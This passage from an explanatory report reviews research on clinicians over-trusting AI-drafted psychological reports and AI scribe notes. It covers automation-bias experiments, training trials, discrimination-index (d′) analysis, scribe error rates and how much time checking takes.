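Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also asked 60 people to decide whether such summaries contained a wrong number. Half the time, the readers could point at a number and see where it came from. This made them about 20% faster and slightly more confident, but no better at finding errors. A clinic would therefore benefit mainly from having fewer wrong numbers in the draft, and clinicians could use the time saved to check the conclusions.

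The researchers acknowledge that the words around a correct number can still be wrong. Software could also take some of those words from the test manual, such as "low average" for a score of 86, but it could not get the conclusions that way.

### Showing validity first and blocking the signature

Software could also compare each validity indicator with the manual's limit and show the result before anything else. In Elena's case, it would show the failed inconsistency scale and leave her depression score out of the draft until the psychologist had recorded whether he could interpret the score. A fixed rule can do this without a language model. The psychologist would still need a way to override the rule, because some failed indicators affect only part of a test. None of the experiments described here tested such a display, so the case for it rests on the fact that careful psychologists already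 check validity before they interpret other scores.

The strictest measure is to block the signature until the psychologist has named a supporting source for each flagged sentence, rewritten it or deleted it. None of these experiments tested this either. The nearest evidence comes from studies that Fogliato and colleagues summarize, in which people had to ask for the AI's advice or wait for it to load. They relied less on the AI and performed better, but needed more time.

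### Routine clicks and misplaced trust

Critics expect that clinicians will soon click through forced steps out of habit. Whether they do probably depends on how often the flags are justified. If a draft has 60 sentences, two of them false, and the software flags 80% of false sentences and 10% of true ones, it will flag an average of 1.6 false sentences and 5.8 true ones per report, so nearly four flags in five will be false alarms. A psychologist who has dismissed several hundred false alarms will dismiss the next flag quickly, with the same complacency the flags were meant to prevent.

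A clinic can reduce the problem by blocking signatures only for mismatches that software can establish by a fixed rule, such as a percentile that contradicts the table or an interpretation of an invalid scale. These flags would seldom be wrong, so the psychologist would have reason to take them seriously. Less certain warnings could appear in the margin without blocking the signature. It also helps to require a response that takes some thought, such as naming the line in the interview that supports a diagnosis, because a psychologist can tick a box marked "reviewed" without reading anything.

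Psychologists can also trust the cues too much. In the example with 60 sentences, the software misses 0.4 false sentences per report, or 40 in 100 reports. A psychologist who reads only the flagged sentences will sign all 40. One who does read the unflagged text may read it less carefully than he would have without the software. Cues can't mark omissions either, because a light or a flag needs a sentence to attach to, and the draft contains no sentence about the ten-year-old's missing glasses.

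Someone must still judge a sentence after the software flags it. Suppose it marks "This accounts for her reduced productivity at work" in red. A psychologist who understands the file will ask what changed in March, while one who doesn't may replace "accounts for" with "may contribute to", see the light turn orange and sign. A better workflow can direct both to the right sentence, but the second psychologist still needs the training or unaided practice proposed under the other two views.

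## Whether training reduces errors from over-trust

To find out whether a course makes clinicians better at catching AI mistakes, researchers have to give the same faulty drafts to clinicians who took the course and clinicians who didn't. Suppose 100 psychologists check the draft about Elena after a course, and 60 of them delete the invented childhood diagnosis. If 60 out of 100 psychologists who didn't take the course also delete it, the course made no difference to this error, but if only 30 do, the course doubled the number who caught it.

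Studies should assign clinicians to the training at random, because those who volunteer are probably more careful already. Testing the same clinicians before and after training is a weaker design, since they may do better the second time just because they know the format. The AI-written drafts used in the test should also include many correct sentences, so that a clinician who distrusts everything doesn't get full marks.

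Few studies meet these conditions. The closest ones tested engineering students and school pupils, while the trials with AI-trained physicians had no untrained comparison group.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Some of the most useful experiments predate language models and come from process control, where people supervise mostly automated equipment. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, identified the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on gauges, but each reading disappeared after ten seconds, and they had to do two small side tasks at the same time.

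All the students heard beforehand that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half of them then practised with an aid that worked perfectly. The other half practised with an aid that gave no alarm for two of ten faults, and the experimenter's feedback made sure they noticed. In the 100-minute test, the aid handled 11 of 14 faults correctly, gave no alarm for two and wrongly diagnosed the last one.

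The first time the alarm failed, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in practice. The second time, 22% and 18% missed it. The warned students had apparently learned from a single failure during the test what the others had learned in practice. The groups were so small that one student shifts these percentages by about ten points, but the first difference is too large to attribute to chance. Psychologists could also learn from the first omission they miss, but it would be in a patient's record, which is a good argument for letting them encounter it in an exercise.

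However, the practice did not make students less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of them carried out the wrong repair, and the proportion was nearly the same in both groups. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006), which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse. Students who had met false diagnoses in practice later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they checked the system no more than the others did while no alarm was sounding.

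A missed alarm resembles an omission in an AI draft, and a wrong diagnosis resembles a false sentence. If people learn to check drafts as these students learned to check the aid, a course that plants only one kind of error will leave trainees as likely as before to miss the other. For example, a trainee who has deleted ten invented diagnoses might still sign a report that doesn't mention Elena's failed inconsistency scale.

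We don't know whether people who find one kind of error in a draft also become warier of other kinds. The spacecraft aid did two jobs, which the students could trust or distrust separately, but report software does more. It copies scores, applies labels, retells the patient's history and explains the findings. A trainee who keeps finding wrong percentiles may learn to distrust the numbers but still trust the history. Until someone tests this, the cautious choice is to plant in practice drafts every kind of error that the trainee will later have to catch.

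About 80% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis hadn't looked at all the gauges that would have shown it was wrong. The other 20% had looked at every one and followed the diagnosis anyway, like the psychologist who read the teacher's form correctly but left the false sentence in. Writing down what the readings implied before deciding might have helped this second group more than another reminder to look.

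### Whether warnings are enough

Two years after the spacecraft experiment, Manzey and Raja Parasuraman reviewed the research on over-trust in automation and were more pessimistic. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), they wrote that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice".

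Manzey's own experiments seem to contradict this, but training can reduce errors without preventing them all. Of the students who had practised with missed alarms, 18% still failed to catch the first missed alarm in the test. A course may well reduce the number of errors that reach the record, but a clinic director should not expect it to make her staff's checking safe to rely on.

The review also found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. A trainee who checks one draft in a quiet classroom has only one task, so a test there may overstate how well the course would work in a busy clinic.

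Instructions do sometimes help. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites a flight-simulator experiment in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than both a control group and people who were only prompted to verify. Explaining why checking matters apparently made the reminder to check more effective.

In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, people selected job applicants with the help of an AI system. Some participants received only general information about the system. Others also learned that it could make errors, and a third group learned that they were responsible for the decision. Those who knew about possible errors checked the system's recommendations more. Stressing responsibility had no such effect, which surprised the researchers because it had reduced automation bias in an earlier flight-simulator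 experiment.

The ethics codes and state laws that govern AI drafts mostly state that the psychologist is responsible. This result suggests that knowing this may not make him open the score file, whereas knowing how often the software is wrong might. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this may be because conscientious people both check more and choose better.

The wording of a warning can matter too. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with help from an AI system that made systematic errors. In one experiment, some participants read that the system was wrong 20% of the time, and others read that it was right 80% of the time. Those who read the error rate followed wrong suggestions less often, although the two statements contain the same information.

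The last experiment included people who classified the samples without AI. They made fewer errors than people who had the AI system and a warning about it, so the warning undid only part of the harm. The task was easy to do unaided, but interpreting a test battery is harder.

Researchers who evaluate a course on checking should compare it with a one-sentence warning as well as with no training, because a three-hour course that works no better than the warning isn't worth the time. In the spacecraft experiment, which made this comparison, participants who had practiced with failures did far better at the first missed alarm than those who had been warned.

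### Trials in which every physician had training

Before testing their traffic light for AI advice, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial that people often cite as evidence about AI training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, which were sound for half of the physicians. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

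Three physicians who didn't know who had received which advice scored the diagnostic reasoning, much as in the later trial.

| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with the 20-hour course | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Physicians without the course | Not tested | Not tested |

After statistical adjustment, the difference between the trained groups was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over six cases, and both groups had sound advice in three of them. If the errors did no harm in those three cases, the average loss in the other three would be about 28 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% of cases with faulty advice.

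About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The average for the group with faulty advice therefore probably includes some people who never read the errors, and those who did may have done worse than that average suggests.

A considerable risk of errors from over-trust remains after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show what the training achieved, because it didn't test untrained physicians. Suppose they would have scored 85% with sound advice and 60% with faulty advice. Their loss of 25 points would be about twice that of the trained physicians, and the course would have been a success. If they would have scored 85% and 73%, the course made no difference. Untrained physicians might even have lost less, because people who haven't learned to use ChatGPT might consult it less often.

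The registered protocol *Trust or Verify?* (2025) gives the study's aim as measuring how much automation bias physicians show and in what patterns, not testing whether training reduces it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians, also leaves that question open, because all of its participants, like those in the first study, had AI training.

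In a reply to the 2025 trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's letter may be misled just as much. To find out how much of the harm came from trust in AI, the trial would have needed another group that received the same errors under a colleague's name.

If people are misled as easily by a colleague as by a language model, the errors are still just as harmful to patients, but lessons on how language models work will help little. Trainees should instead practise checking claims against the patient's file, including claims that a senior psychologist made in an earlier report.

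A study of medical students has a similar gap, because it had no untrained comparison group. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden and colleagues gave all 185 students a lecture on what AI can and can't do before they ranked diagnoses with and without a chatbot. After using the chatbot, 65 students became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 stayed the same. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the chatbot as more influential than the unchanged students did, so students couldn't tell from how influenced they felt whether the chatbot had made them more or less accurate.

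The lecture may have kept the number of students who got worse down to 26, or it may have had no effect. Every student heard it, so comparing the two rankings shows only what happened after students used the chatbot and thought about the case a second time, not whether the lecture helped.

The medical school could have evaluated the lecture by choosing half the class at random to hear it after the exercise instead of before, so everyone would still have been taught. But even a class of 185 is small for this. If 14% of students got worse without the lecture and 7% with it, comparing the two halves would detect the difference only about one time in three at the usual 5% significance level.

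### More errors found, or only more suspicion

Even if researchers include an untrained group and find that trained clinicians catch more errors, they still have to show that the trained clinicians got better at telling false statements from true ones, because people also catch more errors when they simply flag more statements. The invented results below are for one trainee who checked 60 statements before a course and 60 similar ones afterwards.

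| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Sound statements wrongly flagged | 6 of 40 (15%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Share of her flags that were right | 70% | 53% |
| All statements judged correctly | 48 of 60 (80%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |

She also flags ten more sound statements than before and now judges fewer statements correctly overall, so reporting only the top row would wrongly make the course look like a clear success.

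Researchers use the discrimination index, d′ ("d prime"), to measure how well a trainee tells false statements from true ones, separately from how readily she flags statements. The index assumes that every statement raises some doubt in her, and that she flags a statement when her doubt passes a certain threshold. False statements raise more doubt on average, but some true statements sound odd and some false ones sound right. If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means she can't tell true from false. When she lowers her threshold, she flags more statements of both kinds, but d′ stays the same.

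To calculate d′, one converts both percentages into positions on the bell curve, much as a psychologist converts a percentile into a standard score, and subtracts:

d′ = z(share of errors flagged) − z(share of sound statements flagged)

Before: 0.52 − (−1.04) = 1.56

After: 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53

In a spreadsheet, `NORM.S.INV(0.7)-NORM.S.INV(0.15)` gives the first result. The formula fails if someone catches all 20 errors or flags no sound statements, because NORM.S.INV has no value for a rate of 1 or 0, so researchers make a small correction in those cases.

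The trainee's d′ has barely changed, so she is no better at telling errors from sound statements. Her threshold for flagging a statement has fallen from 1.04 to 0.25 standard deviations above the doubt that an average sound statement raises, which means she has become more suspicious. If she had caught 18 errors and still flagged only six sound statements, her d′ would have risen to 2.32.

Extra suspicion can still help if the clinician looks up what she flags instead of deleting it. If she catches four more errors but also raises ten more false alarms, checking the false alarms takes her 20 minutes at two minutes each. Many clinics would gladly accept that. But a teacher could make her more suspicious without a course, by telling her to flag anything she isn't sure about.

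One trainee's results are too uncertain to establish whether she improved. With only 20 errors and 40 sound statements in each test, the change in her d′ has a standard error of nearly 0.6, so she could have improved or declined by a point without the tests revealing it. Averaging over 30 trainees would reduce the standard error due to the small number of test items to about 0.1.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with errors and some without. Accepting a faulty draft counted as over-reliance, and needlessly doubting a sound one counted as under-reliance.

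### Trials with an untrained group

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The control group read a short general introduction to ChatGPT. The other group also read how ChatGPT works, what mistakes it makes and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. They took about four minutes on average to read this longer text. All the pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a solution from ChatGPT. Half of the solutions were wrong.

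| | Control group | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right solutions rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| d′ calculated from these averages | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The trained pupils accepted slightly fewer incorrect solutions, which could easily be chance, but they also rejected more correct ones, and that increase was statistically significant. Most of their extra rejections were of correct solutions, and their ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones (d′) was, if anything, lower. The study gives no sign that this text helped, though with only 36 people it can't establish that reading about AI makes anyone worse at judging it.

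Pupils who took longer to decide rejected more solutions, both wrong and right, and perhaps they took longer because they already had doubts. The result is therefore not a clear reason to tell trainees to slow down.

Across both groups, the pupils found the right answer only 22 of the 69 times they rejected a wrong solution. A psychologist who deletes the claim that slow processing accounts for Elena's trouble at work could likewise replace it with another error. This is one more reason to score the corrected reports as well as the flags.

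The pupils who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so a course evaluated only by feedback forms would have looked successful.

Short texts sometimes work. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated AI systems in earlier experiments.

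*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer course that included practice. At a French school, 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, they and 40 pupils who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts lacked information the chatbot needed.

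Pupils who took the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group, while the two groups accepted good prompts about equally often. When workshop pupils accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the control group. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt, as they should. Their final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

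It is less clear that the pupils who took the workshop became better at recognising poor prompts. Their d′ for telling good prompts from poor ones was 0.53, compared with 0.28 in the control group, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.15). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they had noticed. If a similar course did this for psychologists, it would help those who think a sentence looks odd but sign the report anyway.

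The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, and nobody measured how good the pupils were at science beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking were almost unrelated to how well they did on the problems, which is another reason to test a course by what people do.

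The workshop, which included practice, had somewhat more encouraging results than the reading text. This fits the spacecraft experiment, in which practice with failures worked better than being told about them. But the two school studies also differed in the length of the training, the pupils' ages and the tasks, so we can't conclude that practice explains the difference in results.

Some researchers have tried to teach people where a particular model fails. They use software to find groups of questions that the model often gets wrong, then teach users what those questions have in common. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, write that this approach "has not fully succeeded". When they looked into why, they found that such patterns exist but that the automated methods for discovering them need to improve.

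Stringham and colleagues also propose testing whether people can use a pattern to predict where the model will make mistakes, much as an examiner might ask a trainee to predict which statements in a draft are false. Teaching trainees such a pattern would help only if it holds for the report software they use, and a vendor can change the underlying model at any time.

### What clinical training adds

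In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, the experiment closest to psychological assessment, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to read the records of four children and judge whether each had autism. For two of the children, software underlined behaviours that count towards the diagnosis and suggested an answer. The suggestion was sometimes wrong, and the clinicians didn't know when. About half had completed their medical training, so the study compares levels of clinical training. It can't evaluate a course on checking AI output, because none of the clinicians had any formal education in AI.

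| Accuracy | Still in medical training | Training completed |
|---|---|---|
| When the software was right | 69% | 56% |
| When the software was wrong | 0% | 67% |

The trainees' score of zero when the software's suggestion was wrong is alarming, but the published percentages imply that it rests on only four decisions. Fully trained clinicians made six such decisions and got four right. They also rejected the software's suggestion in 7 of the 16 cases where it was right. They seem to have relied largely on their own judgement whatever the software suggested, so they avoided most of its mistakes but gained little from using it.

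Leroy and colleagues recommend combining the software with AI literacy training. Their results arguably lend at least as much support to the view that trainees should first learn to interpret without AI, though ten decisions are too few to strongly support either view.

A larger study of mammograms also found that experience reduces errors from over-trust but doesn't eliminate them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

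If radiologists with years of experience reading mammograms are that vulnerable to over-trust, a few hours of AI training probably won't protect a psychologist from it. But the radiologists' experience was in reading mammograms, not in catching an AI system's mistakes, and practice with planted errors might teach something that ordinary experience doesn't. The system's first ten suggestions in the study were also all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it.

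## Whether clinicians check carefully in ordinary practice

A psychologist who deletes an invented diagnosis from Elena's report during a course has a quiet room, a teacher and good reason to expect errors. Two years later, she has four reports due by Friday, and the last dozen drafts looked fine. Whether she still checks the draft against the interview notes depends on her working conditions as well as her skill.

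Most of the evidence concerns doctors who use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. A doctor can check much of the draft from memory of the conversation, while a psychologist checking a test report has to go back to the score sheet. The error rates below therefore don't apply to test reports. The evidence on how busy clinicians treat drafts that are nearly always right probably applies better.

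### Editing a draft and checking it

In the survey of school psychologists discussed earlier, Farmer and colleagues collected self-reports from 100 people who used AI at work. Of these, 45 used it for reports, and none of the 45 had it write a whole one. Nearly all users (94%) said they edited AI text before using it. Those who used it for reports estimated that they saved 6.3 hours a week (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 8.1), about twice the estimate from people who used AI for other tasks.

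The 94% probably includes psychologists who were editing emails or other documents, as well as the 45 who were writing reports. If 42 of those 45 had edited their text, the figure would be 93%, and 43 would make it 96%, so the report writers alone couldn't produce 94% unless some of them skipped the question.

A psychologist can also edit a draft without checking it. In the 53-word AI paragraph about Elena, one psychologist could change "reduced productivity at work" to "recent difficulties in her job" and leave every error in place. Another could change about as many words but correct the percentile and replace "impaired" with "low average". A third might check a sound draft line by line and change nothing.

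The same problem affects a figure about doctors' use of AI notes. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026) cites a Californian pilot in which 94.7% of AI notes had no serious error and physicians signed nearly 15% without edits. Bala takes the second figure as a sign that physicians had relaxed. Both figures appear in the pilot's report, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), but they describe different sets of notes. Physicians at UC Davis Health created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and rated the quality of 356. The software vendor supplied editing data for 960, of which 143 (14.9%) were unedited. The report doesn't give the number of unedited notes that contained an error.

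The physicians had no concerns about 242 of the 356 notes they rated (68%). If those notes were typical, a perfectly careful physician could have left about two thirds of all notes unedited. Leaving 15% unedited is therefore not a sign of neglect, and many of the edits must have been matters of taste. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%, while the median across notes was 9%. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking such figures over time, since a physician who stops editing may have become less vigilant. This seems reasonable because it compares physicians with their own earlier editing.

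### One serious error in about twenty notes

The 31 physicians in the pilot were volunteers who had adopted the scribe early. They looked for four kinds of error in drafts from their own visits in July and August 2024, and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if uncorrected. In 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%), at least one error scored 4 or 5. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the physician had not proposed. Another wrongly said a patient had diabetes.

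At this rate, a physician who signs 20 notes a day would receive about one seriously wrong draft a day on average (20 × 0.053 = 1.06), though about one day in three would have none (0.947^20 ≈ 34%). Over 220 working days, he would receive about 235 seriously wrong drafts. If he caught nine in ten, more than 20 would still reach patients' records each year.

The true error rate may be higher, because physicians could report only the errors they noticed. The project team asked each physician to rate 20 drafts and sent repeated reminders, but the median number rated was 11. Most didn't find time to rate all 20, even though they wanted to help and the form took only about 38 seconds to fill in.

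People find it hard to keep looking for rare errors because checking so seldom has a visible benefit. In this example the physician reads about 19 drafts to find one serious error. Skimming saves him time every day, and a careless week feels just like a careful one because he learns that he missed an error only if a patient or a colleague complains.

At the same rate, a psychologist who signs two reports a week would see a seriously wrong draft about once every nine weeks, which would do even less to keep her alert. The real rate could be quite different, because reports on test batteries contain many more claims than most consultation notes. But someone who sees few drafts needs a long time to learn how often her software fails, and she may come to trust it before its first serious error.

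### Why the error counts disagree

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report a much higher count in *One note in three*, a preprint from August 2026. They ran 142 staged or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model listed possible errors and discarded those it rated unimportant. Two models from different companies then checked the remaining 5,898 against the note and the transcript, with instructions to reject any they could justify rejecting. A third model settled disagreements. This process left 618 errors, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one.

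Some of these errors have close parallels in psychological reports. Two of the three scribes wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had examined the patient, recording what the patient said as the doctor's observations. Report software could similarly turn a mother's remark that her son can't sit still into a statement that he was restless during testing. One scribe repeatedly left out the diagnosis the doctor had told the patient he suspected. When a recording was unclear, the scribes, which had no patient record to draw on, sometimes invented the patient's name or sex. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

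Fox and colleagues also tested how much the count depended on their method. For about a fifth of the notes, they had the same model review the same candidate errors under a lenient instruction. The share it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of those notes contained an error, depending on the standard. Buyers who compare two vendors' error rates may therefore be seeing a difference in how the vendors define an error.

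The third study, which Ashok Reddy led for the Veterans Health Administration, appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026 (UW Medicine, 2026). Eleven AI scribes and 18 human note-takers wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Two recordings had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one both speakers wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. Human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest for back pain, where human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes scored 20.3, according to HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human-Generated Visit Notes*. The heart failure scores were closer, at 38.4 for human notes and 32.8 for AI notes, as epocrates reports.

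| Study | Who judged the notes | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | The physicians who held the visits | Something misattributed, missing, invented or biased, with a harm rating of 4 or 5 | 5.3% of notes |
| Taylor and colleagues, milder errors included | The same physicians | The same, with a harm rating of 1 or more | 32% of notes |
| Fox and colleagues | AI models with the transcript | Something missing, added, wrong or misplaced that the models could not defend | 31.3% of notes |
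| Veterans Health Administration | Six raters per note, who didn't know its origin | No error count; ten qualities such as accuracy and thoroughness, each scored out of 5 | Human notes better in all five cases |

The two figures near 32% could easily have differed if Fox and colleagues had chosen another instruction, so their similarity is weak evidence of agreement. Quality scores can also be unreliable. In research that Fox and colleagues cite, two raters scored the same 220 emergency department notes with an earlier version of the scale used in the veterans' study, and their scores correlated at only 0.07.

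Fox and colleagues also have a commercial interest because they sell tools for evaluating AI, although SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) points out that none of their products were involved in the measurements. None of the three studies counts the errors left after a clinician had reviewed and signed the note, which are the errors that matter to the next reader.

### What human reviewers catch

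*For the record*, a review of software for clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Readers can often spot speech-recognition errors because a misheard word tends to stop the sentence from making sense. Review may work less well on a language model's mistakes, which usually appear in well-formed sentences.

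Omissions are harder to catch. In a study by Bedi and colleagues (2026), clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the census of scribes, describes that figure as an optimistic upper bound. It also cites a study in which 12 radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could detect from the report alone. The best found 92% and the worst 42%. A psychologist checking a test battery report has a harder task, because nothing in the draft about the ten-year-old girl shows that it leaves out her glasses.

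AI summaries of patients' charts resemble test reports more closely, because the source is a file. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* found that missing information was the main problem and concluded that physicians may need easy access to the source data to verify a summary. Missing details may be common in mental health too. According to SmarterArticles, Ontario's Auditor General reported that 17 of 20 approved AI scribes missed important details about patients' mental health in simulated recordings.

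In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an AI judge counted 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 AI-drafted replies to patients that clinicians used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they discarded. The clinicians apparently noticed many of the worse drafts. Some subtle omissions, such as failing to send a patient for more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. The difference was at most 1.1 percentage points, or one or two messages out of 132, so it is only weak evidence that clinicians miss such omissions.

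Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's preprint in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the software may have flagged harmless wording.

Asking clinicians to judge the flags may not show whether the errors are real. Fox and colleagues had two clinicians review samples of the errors their models had found, mixed with candidates the models had rejected. One clinician judged 29 of 30 items to be real errors and the other all 16, including the 13 rejected candidates. The researchers concede that nearly all the items may have been real errors, or that clinicians may tend to accept whatever they are asked to check. If the second explanation is right, psychologists who review software warnings could over-trust those too.

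### How a false statement spreads

Patients have begun to find such errors themselves. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several cases collected by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One patient read that they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, because an AI scribe had dropped the word "null" from the test result. In another case, the note recorded that the doctor had told the patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. These reported cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, but they show that false statements get past clinicians and reach patients.

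Healthwatch warned that the errors may stay in the record "if the patient doesn't catch them". But patients are poorly placed to catch errors in a test report, and a ten-year-old won't read hers. Someone who has never taken Prozac will notice it in a letter, and Elena would probably notice a childhood diagnosis she never had, but she can't tell that a score of 86 belongs at the 18th percentile or that her depression score means nothing.

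Suppose Elena's psychologist had signed the draft unchanged. A year later, her family doctor refers her to a psychiatrist and copies "ADHD diagnosed in childhood" from the report into the letter. The psychiatrist finds the diagnosis in two documents and has no reason to suspect that one came from the other. He repeats it in his notes. When another psychologist later tests Elena, the report software uses all three documents, and its draft includes a well-documented history of ADHD.

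By then, a careful check may no longer help. The new psychologist traces the sentence to its source, as she learned to do, and finds three documents that support it, because the false statement is now part of the source data. To discover the mistake, she would have to ask Elena or trace the claim back to the first psychologist's interview notes, which may not be in the shared record. Even if he corrects his own report, the letter and the psychiatrist's notes will still contain the diagnosis.

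Human-written notes also contain errors, which spread through copying in the same way. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), evaluators found an average of more than one incorrect statement and almost four omissions per human-written note. AI software that summarizes a record can also repeat an old error without anyone deciding to copy it. Clinicians can still stop an error from spreading by questioning an old diagnosis before passing it on, but only if they have time.

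### The time checking takes

Some of the time saved by using an AI draft comes from checking less. If two psychologists use the same software but only one rereads the scores, the other will report saving more time. Farmer and colleagues' figure of 6.3 hours a week therefore probably depends on how thoroughly the psychologists checked. The figure is also an estimate from memory, which is a reason for caution. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that many clinicians felt less burdened by AI-drafted replies, although the measured time savings were inconsistent.

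The publisher PAR makes a similar claim for its AI Report Writer, but its figures are inconsistent. In November 2025, PAR wrote that the software cuts report time in half and saves frequent users an average of six hours a week. PAR's announcement *Putting Psychologists at the Center* (January 2026) says the average school psychologist spends 25 hours a week writing reports and describes the saving as "up to six hours". Halving 25 hours would save over 12. The same announcement introduces a partnership with Adam Lockwood, whom Psychology Today lists as a co-author of Farmer's survey. The survey came out before the announcement, but its figure of 6.3 hours isn't quite as independent of PAR's six as it looks.

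*For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft consultation note, and adds that such measurements are uncommon. At that pace, a clinician with 20 notes a day would spend 90 minutes editing them. In the 2022 study of human-written notes, evaluators took just over 1.5 minutes to read and correct each one.

These minutes matter because the daily saving is small. HealthDay (2026) reports a study of five hospitals in which the doctors who used scribes most saved a little over half an hour a day after a year. That figure presumably already accounts for whatever checking they did. Half an hour spread over 20 notes is 1.5 minutes per note, so a doctor who spent 1.5 minutes longer on every draft would lose nearly all of the saving. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, some clinicians said that editing and proofreading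 offset the time saved.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing an AI reply to a patient than they would need to write one. The researchers reached this conclusion after analysing 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, apparently by comparing AI replies with doctors' own rather than by timing doctors at work.

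None of these studies timed psychologists checking test reports, so we can only estimate whether careful checking would use up the time they save. Suppose a school psychologist writes three reports a week and spends 40 more minutes checking each one than she does now, or two more hours in total. If she does save 6.3 hours, she would still come out 4.3 hours ahead, or 2.6 hours at the lower end of Farmer and colleagues' estimate. Psychologists write few, long reports, so they can probably fit in a thorough check more easily than a doctor with 20 short notes can.

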